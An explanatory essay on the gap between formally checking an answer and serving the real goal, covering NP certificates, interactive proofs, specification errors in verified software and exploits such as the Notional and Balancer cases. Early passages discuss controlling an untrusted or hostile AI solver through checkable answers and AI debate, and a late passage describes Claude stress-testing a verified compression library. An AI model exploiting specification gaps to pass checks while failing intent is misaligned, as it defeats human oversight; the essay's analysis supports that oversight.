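# When a verified answer meets the formal check but not the real goal

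## Handing a hard problem to a solver and checking its answer

For many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. People can give such a problem to a solver they have no reason to trust, now usually an AI system, and accept only an answer that passes a mechanical check. Programmers use this method to prove properties of software, and mathematicians now accept machine-written proofs that pass such a check. But the check covers only what somebody wrote down, and people do not always write down what they want, so an answer can meet every written condition and still be useless or harmful to the person who asked for it.

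### An exam timetable

Suppose a college registrar has to schedule twelve exams in three rooms over four sessions. Each exam needs a room with enough seats for its students, and no student may have two exams in the same session. There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to assign the exams to the twelve available slots, and the registrar has no obvious way to tell in advance which ones will work.

Checking a finished timetable takes a few minutes. The registrar checks that every exam appears once, compares twelve enrolment figures with twelve seat counts, and looks up each pair of exams held at the same time in a list of exams that have students in common. Each session has three such pairs, making twelve in all, so she makes 24 comparisons. If the college schedules 24 exams over eight sessions instead, the comparisons double to 48, while the number of possible arrangements grows to 24!, about 6 ×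 10²³, more than a million billion times as many as before.

Good timetabling software places the exams that are hardest to schedule first and abandons a partial timetable as soon as two exams clash, rather than trying arrangements one at a time. This works well enough for most real colleges, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every list of exams as the lists get longer.

The *solver* is the person or program that produces the timetable. The timetable is a *certificate*, evidence short enough to examine that lets the registrar confirm the problem has a solution. For a theorem, the certificate is a written proof. The *check* is the mechanical procedure that accepts or rejects what the solver returns. The *specification* is the formal written statement of what the check requires, here the two conditions and the seat counts and student lists they refer to. The *intent* is what the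 registrar wants from the timetable, including anything she never thought to write down.

Complexity theorists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a quick procedure can confirm. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives a more general version of the formal definition. In the ordinary version, a set L of problem instances is in NP if there is a polynomial-time machine M such that x is in L exactly when some certificate w, of length polynomial in the length of x, makes M(x, w) = 1. In the registrar's case, x is the list of exams, rooms and shared students, w is a timetable and M is the check. "Polynomial", the theorists' working idea of "quick", means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³.

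The registrar does not need to trust the solver or know how it works. The 24 comparisons expose any clash, so a timetable that passes has none, even if a rival college wrote the solver to cause trouble. But if the solver returns nothing, the registrar learns very little, because there may be no clash-free timetable, or the solver may have failed to find one or withheld it.

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to a hostile solver much cleverer than its users. He identified problems whose constraints can be checked automatically as the natural ones to give it, though he later withdrew the particular scheme he had built on this idea. A later proposal along the same lines identified its main obstacle as the lack of a mathematical definition of the questions people want to solve.

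The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The NP genie*, took the idea outside mathematics. His genie answers a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which settles the matter for every competent person who examines it, whether or not they trust the genie. If it gives the location of the lost Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, a ship can go and look. Readers of the post soon found cases that were harder to check. Ernest Davis wondered how anyone who dug up the remains of the Ark of the Covenant, another of Aaronson's examples, could verify what they were. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz imagined asking for a plan to solve climate change and objected that the plans that would work and the plans that sound good to people are different sets. This objection is serious because, while wreckage on the seabed would show whether the answer about the flight was right, the only available check on a climate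 plan is somebody's impression of it, which is a poor guide to whether the plan would work.

Many tasks fall somewhere between the timetable and the climate plan. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares tasks by how hard they are to check relative to how hard they are to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases, can make a task easier to check.

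Wei also argues that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely follows the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Engineers can often make checks faster and run more of them at once with better tools and more computers. Agreement on what is good, and a verdict that follows quality, are harder to achieve because they depend on whether somebody wrote down the right thing. It is easy to overestimate how well a task meets these two conditions. For example, Wei says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can confirm that the photos load, but can't tell from that kind of check whether the site leaks its users' passwords, and most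 owners would count password security as part of "working properly".

### Questions without a short certificate

Some questions seem to have no certificate that anyone could read. Suppose the registrar with 24 exams hopes to reuse last year's timetable, leaving room sizes aside. For each year she draws a chart with a dot for every exam and a line between any two exams that share a student. She asks the solver whether this year's chart is last year's with the exams renamed. The solver can prove a "yes" by supplying the renaming, which she can check line by line, but to prove a "no" it would apparently have to show that each of the 24! possible renamings fails.

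An *interactive proof* replaces the written certificate with questioning. The registrar secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two charts, redraws it with the dots shuffled and the names left off, and asks the solver which year it came from. If the charts really differ, a powerful enough solver can always tell. If they are the same chart under different names, the redrawn version doesn't reveal which one she chose, and the solver can only guess, however clever it is. She repeats this twenty times with fresh coin tosses. A solver that has given a false "no" has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of passing all twenty rounds.

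Theorists call the solver in such a protocol the prover and the party who runs the check the verifier, and their results apply to much more than charts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recount the main ones. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that fits into a polynomial amount of memory, even one that runs for an exponential time, by questioning a prover of unlimited power. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can encode a certificate so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits gets meaningful evidence about whether it is correct. More recent protocols deal with ordinary delegated computing, where the verifier can check the work in far less time than it would take to redo it.

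All of these methods need a task with a mathematically precise definition, such as the timetable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a contract, which has no such definition. A misplaced comma can cost millions, and a human reader, perhaps a judge, ultimately has to settle what a passage means. In a mathematical model, this kind of human judgment is a black box that returns verdicts but whose workings the verifier cannot inspect. When a computation can consult a black box, the theorems about interactive proofs no longer hold in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose setting two AI systems against each other, one arguing for an answer and the other against it. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the verifier then needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation. The debaters must be able to lay out reasoning that people could have judged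 correctly with enough time and care. The scheme saves a great deal of human effort, but its standard of correctness is still human judgment, so its guarantee is no better than that judgment would be after long study.

### How far apart solving and checking are

The arrangement is useful only where solving is harder than checking, and nobody has proved that this is true for NP as a whole. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, a computer can quickly find any answer that it can quickly check, although "quickly" here means only in polynomial time.

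Most researchers suspect that the classes differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but a proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that look nothing like a search. Lance Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a joke algorithm meant to decide whether a network contains a large group of mutually linked points by comparing certain numbers computed from the whole network. The algorithm does not work, but a proof that P and NP differ would have to rule it out, and infinitely many stranger ones too. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in June 2026 that he saw no viable approach to the question and did not expect any human or machine to settle it in his lifetime.

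In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which describes the gap between solving a problem and checking its answer more precisely. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which mentions at most three of them ("x is true, or y is false, or z is true"). Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list, while trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that for some constant ε > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time. Better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n.

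The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and, some hours later, Anthropic published algorithms, both produced by AI models, that beat the conjectured limit. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives their running time as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)). The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but only barely, since for large n it still overtakes n^0.99 and every other power of n below n itself. Brunner and colleagues therefore suggest returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt, under which no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many hardness results for other problems still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents.

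None of this helps the registrar find a timetable faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates how large a problem must be before algorithms of this kind overtake the best earlier ones. In the paper's simplified model, they bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe contains fewer than 2^300 atoms, so for any problem that someone could write down, the gap between solving and checking is as wide as it was before October. The theoretical case for that gap is somewhat weaker. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, though it had at least one prominent doubter, Ryan Williams of MIT. He told AFP that he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

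### Verification and validation

The refutation reached the public through the same arrangement the registrar uses. An AI model was the solver, a formal proof was the certificate, and the check was done in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm each step of a proof. According to Tamindir's Turkish report *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), OpenAI dates its model's result to 16 October and the completed Lean check to the following day. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien says in the report that he expects the proof to hold up, but that people must still check whether the statement proved in Lean is the one the paper makes.

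Root.cz's Czech report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker running time than the published paper. The difference is harmless, because any exponent that grows more slowly than n refutes the hypothesis. But Lean could not have established that it was harmless. Somebody had to know the purpose of the result and check the formal statement against it.

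Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether the answer meets the specification, from *validation*, which is checking whether the specification describes the right thing. The software engineer Barry Boehm put them as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A formal check can verify an answer equally well whether the solver is friendly or hostile, but it can't validate the specification because the intent isn't one of its inputs.

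Suppose the registrar's solver returns a timetable that passes all 24 comparisons. It gives one student three exams in a row on the same day, and it puts an exam for another student, who uses a wheelchair, in a room up two flights of stairs. The registrar would have ruled out both if she had thought of them, but her two conditions don't cover rest or stairs. The timetable correctly solves the problem she wrote down, but she doesn't yet know how much that problem differs from the one she wanted to solve.

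## What a passed check proves and what it leaves out

Let S be the set of timetables that meet the registrar's specification, and G the set that would serve her intent. The timetable that sends a wheelchair user up two flights of stairs is in S but not in G, so it is a *false acceptance*. The opposite error is a *false rejection*, an answer in G but not in S. For example, if a student is happy to sit two clashing exams one after the other, supervised in between, a timetable with that clash would suit everybody but fail the check.

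A specification is *adequate* if it allows no false acceptances, so that S lies wholly inside G. An adequate specification can still be useless, since one that no timetable can meet is adequate simply because its S is empty. At the other extreme, a *vacuous* specification rules out so little that almost any answer is in S. Adding a condition can only shrink S, which may remove false acceptances but may also create false rejections. If the registrar bans exams in consecutive sessions for every student, the exams may no longer fit into four sessions.

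A stronger proof makes it more certain that an answer is in S, but it doesn't change S, which depends only on what the specification requires, or G, which depends only on what the registrar wants. A faulty checker may let through answers outside S, and repairing it prevents that. Even a perfect checker lets through every false acceptance, since all of them are in S. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, doubts that a better programming language can help much, because for most software the outside world determines whether a specification suits its purpose.

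### Sorting a list

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. Given 3, 1, 2, the program may return 1, 2, 3. It may also return 5 and 900, just 7, or an empty list, which has no two numbers in the wrong order. A program that always returns an empty list therefore meets the specification, and the proof is very short. The specification leaves out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, by the computer scientist John Regehr, lists this omission among the famous examples of faulty specifications.

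The missing condition is that the output has the same items as the input. It excludes the empty list, the 7 and the 900, and leaves only 1, 2, 3. The condition has to count repetitions. If it requires only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, the program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose an entry. "Increasing" also has to mean that each number is no smaller than the one before, because if each had to be larger, no output would be acceptable for 3, 1, 3.

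With these repairs, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, but many programs are still acceptable, including one that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers. Regehr mentions a traditional definition of correctness under which a program may run forever, as long as any result it returns is right. A program that never finishes is little use in a device that needs the answer. If the items are exam entries sorted by date instead of bare numbers, two entries with the same date can come out in either order, and that order may matter to someone.

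Everyone understands sorting in the same way, and there are few ways to get it wrong. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) uses a slightly harder task, in which a program must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. He rules out 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Once he rules out negative numbers as well, 13 has no acceptable answer, and somebody has to decide what the program should do with a prime.

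### From the wish to the running program

Real software has more places for such errors to get in. Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave described them in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). In their model a requirement is a statement about the world, such as "no student has to climb stairs". A specification covers only the events and facts that the world and the machine share, such as the entries in a room list. Because a machine can't detect most of what people care about, assumptions about the world have to fill the gap, for instance that the list marks every room that has no lift. Two implications hold the model together:

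- assumptions about the world + specification ⇒ requirement
- program + computer ⇒ specification

If both are valid and the assumptions are true, running the program on that computer brings about the requirement.

Smith's main example shows what happens when an assumption is false. On 5 October 1960 the American missile warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat judged an attack very unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

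In the terms of the reference model, the requirement was an alarm when missiles were coming and at no other time. The computer could detect only echoes, so its specification had to be something like "raise the alarm at echoes of this kind", with the added assumption that only missiles return them. The requirement follows logically from the two together. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith's point is that a proof would not have helped, because both implications could have been valid and the moon would still have set off the alarm.

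Wishes are turned into requirements even earlier, and Smith asks whose wish should count. In his example, the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without serving the people's wish for peace.

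| Link | Error that can enter | Does a proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to requirement | People leave out something they care about, or state the wrong person's wish | No |
| Requirement to specification | The specification is too weak to bring about the requirement, even if the assumptions are true | Yes, if somebody has written both, and the assumptions, in formal terms |
| Assumptions to world | An assumption is false, like the one about echoes | No |
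| Specification to program | The program has a bug | Yes, within a mathematical model of how programs run |
| Model to running machine | The language, compiler or chip behaves differently from the model | Only in part, because each further proof needs a model of its own |

Most program proofs cover only the fourth row, and even there a lot depends on the model. Regehr once heard a well-known researcher argue that a piece of C code had certain properties, and pointed out that the argument didn't rule out attacks that corrupt the program's memory. The researcher replied that the result held in a model of C where memory errors don't occur.

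*The Engineering Roles of Requirements and Specification* criticizes the reference model for not explaining how to use these distinctions to help assure that a system is valid. The model shows the designers of a warning station that they rely on an assumption about echoes, but they have to find out separately whether the assumption is true.

### Who reads the specification

The best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), appeared when researchers had verified only very small programs. It first describes how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people find errors as they restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that nobody would do this for a program's verification. They imagine a programmer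 who feeds 300 lines into a verifier and returns hours later to 20,000 lines of verification that no one will ever read.

They also predicted, wrongly, that the verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program. An Australian team verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a proof language, for a single project. Nobody has to read those lines. A retrospective in Communications of the ACM grants that people still come to trust a proof through a social process, but with a tool like Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, that process only has to cover the tool's small logical core.

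De Millo and colleagues raised another objection that no proof checker resolves. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. They add that the specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems and can change daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for uphill and downhill.

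Readers took this further in letters to the journal, published as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Joshua Turner argued that a machine-readable specification is just another program, with the same kinds of mistakes, so a verifier could show only that two programs did the same thing. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience of statistical software, wrote that users find specification errors very quickly but that fixing them often means rewriting much of the system. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 40 percent of their maintenance time on enhancements for users and 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Some of those enhancements must have been for things users only later decided they wanted, so the 40 percent doesn't measure specification errors alone.

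The usual reply to Turner is that a specification is much shorter than the program and easier to review, because it describes the result, not how to get there. Smith, himself a critic, gives a good example of a specification: "Make one milk delivery at each store, driving the shortest possible distance in total." The corresponding program has to list every turn. The two conditions for sorting also stay the same however elaborate the sorting program becomes, so a reviewer who reads them instead of the program saves a lot of work.

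This reply works for sorting and for the registrar's two conditions, but not for the railway payroll, where any specification that leaves out one of the 3,000 rates is wrong. A short specification can also be hard to check. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would prove, for every set of shops, that a route is the shortest possible, so a practical check would need a different condition, such as a limit on the total distance. A single sentence can also be incomplete, as the one about milk is, because it leaves out the shops' opening hours.

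Someone also has to review the specifications. Keles recalls that people used to assume a "formally verified" system had a meaningful specification, since the researchers' reputations depended on it. Systems like seL4 and the C compiler CompCert went through extensive peer review, and other researchers built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than the same small community can review. De Millo and colleagues worried that nobody would read the proofs, which no longer matters much, but it is very important that someone reads the specifications.

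### Programs as physical objects

The philosopher James Fetzer attacked the last step, from the model to the machine. In *Program Verification* (1988) he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures suited to deduction, from programs, which he called causal models of those structures. He argued that because a program runs on a physical computer, only experience can show how it will behave. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He had in mind claims like one by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that deductive reasoning from a program's text can, in principle, reveal all the consequences of executing it.

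Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denying that their field had ever promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised one. He said he did not think verification useless and objected only to pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee how a program would perform. Both sides could quote Hoare, who in 1969 had promised confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which makes an exception for the hardware.

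William Bevier and two colleagues replied more calmly. They argued that a sufficiently detailed description of a computer, down to its logic gates, leaves only a tiny gap between the mathematics and the machine, and that anyone who refuses to cross that gap must also give up physical science. The logician Jon Barwise discusses their letter in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) and broadly agrees. He thinks program verification is no worse off than other applied mathematics, provided that people remember the difference between a model and what it models.

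A mailing-list post by Ladkin (2019), titled *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation using a specification that is logically equivalent to TRUE. Every program meets this specification, including real programs on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. This shows that Fetzer's "impossible" was too strong, but the refutation relies on a vacuous specification, so the proof gives the reader no information about the program.

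Experience has mostly supported Fetzer's critics. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that the bugs found in CompCert were in its unverified parts, and thinks Fetzer's argument has force only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. The argument matters even less to the registrar. Her solver delivers a timetable, so she depends on a computer only if one makes the 24 comparisons for her.

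### Specifying the environment

Smith's argument has lasted better than Fetzer's because it applies even if every computer works perfectly. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model of the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Any usable model leaves out most of the world, but a machine acts in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. Some traffic lights, for example, rely on metal detectors under the road, and bicycles don't contain enough iron to trigger them. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith saw no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. A simulation can't fill that gap, because it runs on a model too.

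A contract for a refrigerator might require it to stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A cool plastic bag could meet these terms, and so could a refrigerator that flings things across the kitchen when someone opens the door, so the contract allows false acceptances. It also produces false rejections, because a good refrigerator fails the temperature condition if the customer unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside.

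One answer is to specify the environment as well. The manufacturer can promise 3 to 6 degrees on condition that the power is on and nothing inside gives off more than a stated amount of heat, which rules out the toaster. The radar designers can likewise add the moon to their list of things that return echoes. The moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds to arrive, while an echo from a missile within range takes a small fraction of a second, so they can program the computer to ignore late echoes. They can then prove that, if the list is complete, only missiles will set off the alarm.

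The proof now depends on the list being complete. Proving that would require a wider model containing everything that could return an echo, and then someone could ask whether that model is complete. Specifying the environment therefore doesn't end the regress. Barwise makes the general point that a theorem about a model applies to the world if the model fits well enough, and that there is usually no way to prove that it does.

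Moving the regress is often still worthwhile, because the assumption about echoes is now on paper, where an astronomer who knows nothing about programming can read it and object. The regress can also move to a place where evidence is easier to get. Regehr describes a model of the ARM processor that has unusually good support. Its author proved that one version of the hardware implements it, anyone can run it and compare the results with a real chip, and many research groups have used it. Keles describes recent work that proves properties of compiled machine code, which removes the need to trust a compiler or model the programming language. The proofs still depend on models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, but a great many programs share these models, so every test of them supports many proofs.

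Other assumptions are much harder to state precisely. Regehr knew of no clear way to formalise "never enters a no-fly zone" for a drone. A faithful model would have to include aerodynamics, a jet engine, sensors and a network of computers. Smith thought models worked best in areas like warehouse inventories, where people have already settled which objects and properties matter, and worst where the outcome depends on what other people intend.

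At some point people have to stop proving things and look at how the system behaves. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told Paulson that the team still tests its verified code, partly to confirm that the code offers other programs the interface the team intended. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, was one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer. In a later column, quoted by egdaylight, she wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, most of these accidents begin with mistakes made before there is anything to verify.

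## Specification errors found in verified software

Leveson's remark was about all software. Verified software is a better test of it, because the proof should already have removed the ordinary bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in three verified programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each program keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages go missing. The procedures that keep them consistent, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program.

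Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. One of the tools treated a crash of the prover as success, so any program could pass, even one that asserted something false. The remaining eleven bugs were in the "shim layer", the small amount of unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

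### Clauses that rule nothing out

Notional Finance runs a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain using a smart contract, a program that holds users' money and pays it out automatically. Borrowers have to deposit collateral, and the contract adds up what an account holds before it lends, normally by going through a list of the account's currencies. One special type of account, intended mainly for professional traders, also has a main currency, which the contract stores separately and should not repeat on the list.

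In January 2022 a pseudonymous hacker reported a way to record the same currency both as an account's main currency and on the account's currency list. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* gives the steps. The attacker opens a special account with ether as its main currency and deposits DAI, a currency pegged to the dollar. The contract correctly adds DAI to the list. The attacker then makes DAI the main currency, but the contract fails to remove it from the list. A deposit of 100 DAI now counts as 200, so the attacker can borrow more than the collateral is worth. The hacker tested this on a private copy of the blockchain and drained all 26.2 million DAI from the market.

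Nobody lost any money. Notional disabled the feature within an hour and paid the hacker $1 million. Three firms had already audited the contract's code, and Certora had formally verified it. According to Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report*, one of the formal checks was meant specifically to catch this flaw but was constructed incorrectly. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, traces the failure to a vacuous part of the specification. Certora's *5 Myths about Formally Verifying Smart Contracts* (2022) gives a simple example of a vacuous clause: if x equals 5, then x is greater than 0. The whole clause is true whatever x is.

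One of Chapar's test programs had a similar clause. In the test, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message announcing it, and anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The program waited for the message to arrive and then checked that the message, instead of the photo, was not empty, so the check could never fail.

Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year re-examining 169 proofs that Amazon Web Services had published for one of its basic C libraries (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They found no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications. One faulty specification, in simplified form, checked a property only when a number a was less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. No number meets both conditions, so the check never ran and the proof always passed. Amazon's tool reported which lines of code each proof reached, but these reports had not exposed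 the error, which may have been there for years.

The faulty clause can also be in someone else's code. CertiK, a firm that audits smart contracts, was verifying a contract that creates a new coin and should leave its owner with the right to issue more. After the proof passed, the auditors changed the contract to destroy this right as a check, and found that the proof still passed and that they could even prove the statement "false".

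The cause was the specification of a library function that looks up an address. The tool could not yet express the function's real result, so the specification contained a placeholder under which the address was always 0. CertiK's contract continues only if the address is 0x1234. The tool correctly deduced that, under this specification, the contract always stops before it finishes, so any statement about what happens after it finishes is true.

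### Specifications that are too weak

A client that gets no answer from a server sends its request again, so the server may receive the same request twice and must carry it out only once. Otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter adds 2. IronFleet's code handled duplicate requests correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off duplicate removal, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

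IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, that their definition of correctness for such a system didn't cover duplicates, and that an application could remove them itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that people building applications on such a system generally expect it to remove duplicates for them. Both sides agreed about what the specification allowed but disagreed about the intent. The developers added a comment to the source code saying that the specification doesn't cover duplicates.

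Verified versions of leftpad meet a specification that is right for most users and wrong for some. Leftpad is a small program that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, collects versions that people have proved correct. His *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, October 2025) responds to an article arguing that most of them have bugs. The proofs show that the result is as long as the requested width, or as long as the original text if that is longer. But a Hebrew letter with three small marks attached can count as four characters while taking up one space on the screen, so the version proved in Lean adds three too few dashes when padding it with dashes.

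People want the text to line up on the screen, and Wayne explains why nobody proved that it does. The core specification of Unicode, the standard for representing the world's scripts, is 1,243 pages long, and even a proof that covered all of it might not be enough. Five vertical bars and five capital Ms are both five characters long, but whether they look equally wide depends on the font. He finds that this difficulty comes up often with human and business concepts, and much less with mathematical ones.

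A specification can also define the wrong answer as correct. Symbolic Software (2026) found an example in the verified cryptographic library libcrux, in the specification for part of the encryption standard ML-KEM. The function has to multiply a number by 3329, divide by a power of two and round to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder, but the specification added 1664 whatever the divisor was. If the number is 1 and the divisor is 16, the correct calculation is (3329 + 8) / 16, which gives 208, whereas the specification gives (3329 + 1664) / 16, or 312.

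Correct code would fail this specification, and any code that met it would be wrong. Trying to prove correct code against the specification should therefore expose the error. The error can survive only if the code has the same mistake or nobody has finished the proof. Proving correct code would not expose a specification that is too weak, because correct code satisfies it.

### Properties that nobody wrote down

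Balancer is an exchange where people trade through shared pools of currencies. On 3 November 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from it across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Certora had verified the affected pools in 2022, but the attackers did not need to break either of two rules it had proved. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), these rules were that users' shares in a pool never add up to more than the pool's total number of shares, and that nobody can create new shares without adding assets.

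When a trader asks for an exact amount of one currency, a Balancer pool calculates how much of another to charge. The code rounded the requested amount down, so it charged slightly too little. The developers wrote in a comment that the effect should be minimal. That is true in a full pool, where one unit among billions makes no difference. The attackers first reduced the pool's holdings to a tiny amount, which made the rounding error a significant part of the price. They then traded until the pool's shares had lost much of their value.

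Certora has since identified two rules that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one currency for another and back never yields a profit, and no operation reduces the value of a share. Both rules are simple, and probably no one at Balancer would have objected to them in 2022. But a prover checks only the rules it is given, and these two were not included.

The same kind of omission affected WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack on it. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point and installs a new key for encrypting its traffic after the third. If the access point gets no reply to the third message, it sends the message again. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the device install the same key twice. Each time, the device also resets a counter that it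 uses to encrypt every packet. If counter values repeat under the same key, an attacker may be able to work out what the packets contain.

Researchers had proved this exchange of messages secure years earlier. They showed that the key stays secret and that each side is communicating with the party it expects. Both properties still hold during the attack, but the researchers' model didn't cover when or how often a device installs the key.

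### False assumptions about the environment

Most of the shim-layer bugs, like the false alarm at Thule, came from a false assumption. Chapar's proof assumes a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose a message or deliver it twice. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer one. When an update was lost, users of the server it was sent to never saw it.

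Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in their model. But they had already written down that assumption when they chose UDP. Somebody still had to compare it with the network the servers would use.

Verdi's unproved code wrongly assumed that the operating system always delivers a client's request in one piece, and that a write to disk either completes or has no effect. A crash partway through a write could leave a server unable to restart until an administrator repaired its records by hand. If the operating system failed to open a file of saved data for a temporary reason, such as having too many files open, the server treated the file as if it had never existed and answered clients as though the operations recorded in it had never happened.

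IronFleet had the fewest unproved components of the three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its shim layer. For instance, its developers had proved that every message fits into a single UDP packet. Verdi had no such proof, and a Verdi server that fell a few hundred requests behind the others could crash when it received one large message containing everything it had missed.

A proof can also depend on an assumption about another part of the same program. To keep Amazon's proofs manageable, the verifiers replaced some functions with short descriptions of what they do. One of these functions deletes an entry from a table, but its description left out that the number of entries goes down by one. The proof then applied to a table that could not exist in the real program, and according to Priya and colleagues this hid a second mistake in the specification.

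### The model and the running code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. A pair of programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. But the project also had proofs about the compression format, and according to Lean (2026), the program passed the test suite.

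Anthropic's Claude attacked the program with malformed files. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that Claude would not assume there was nothing to find. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. That error affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

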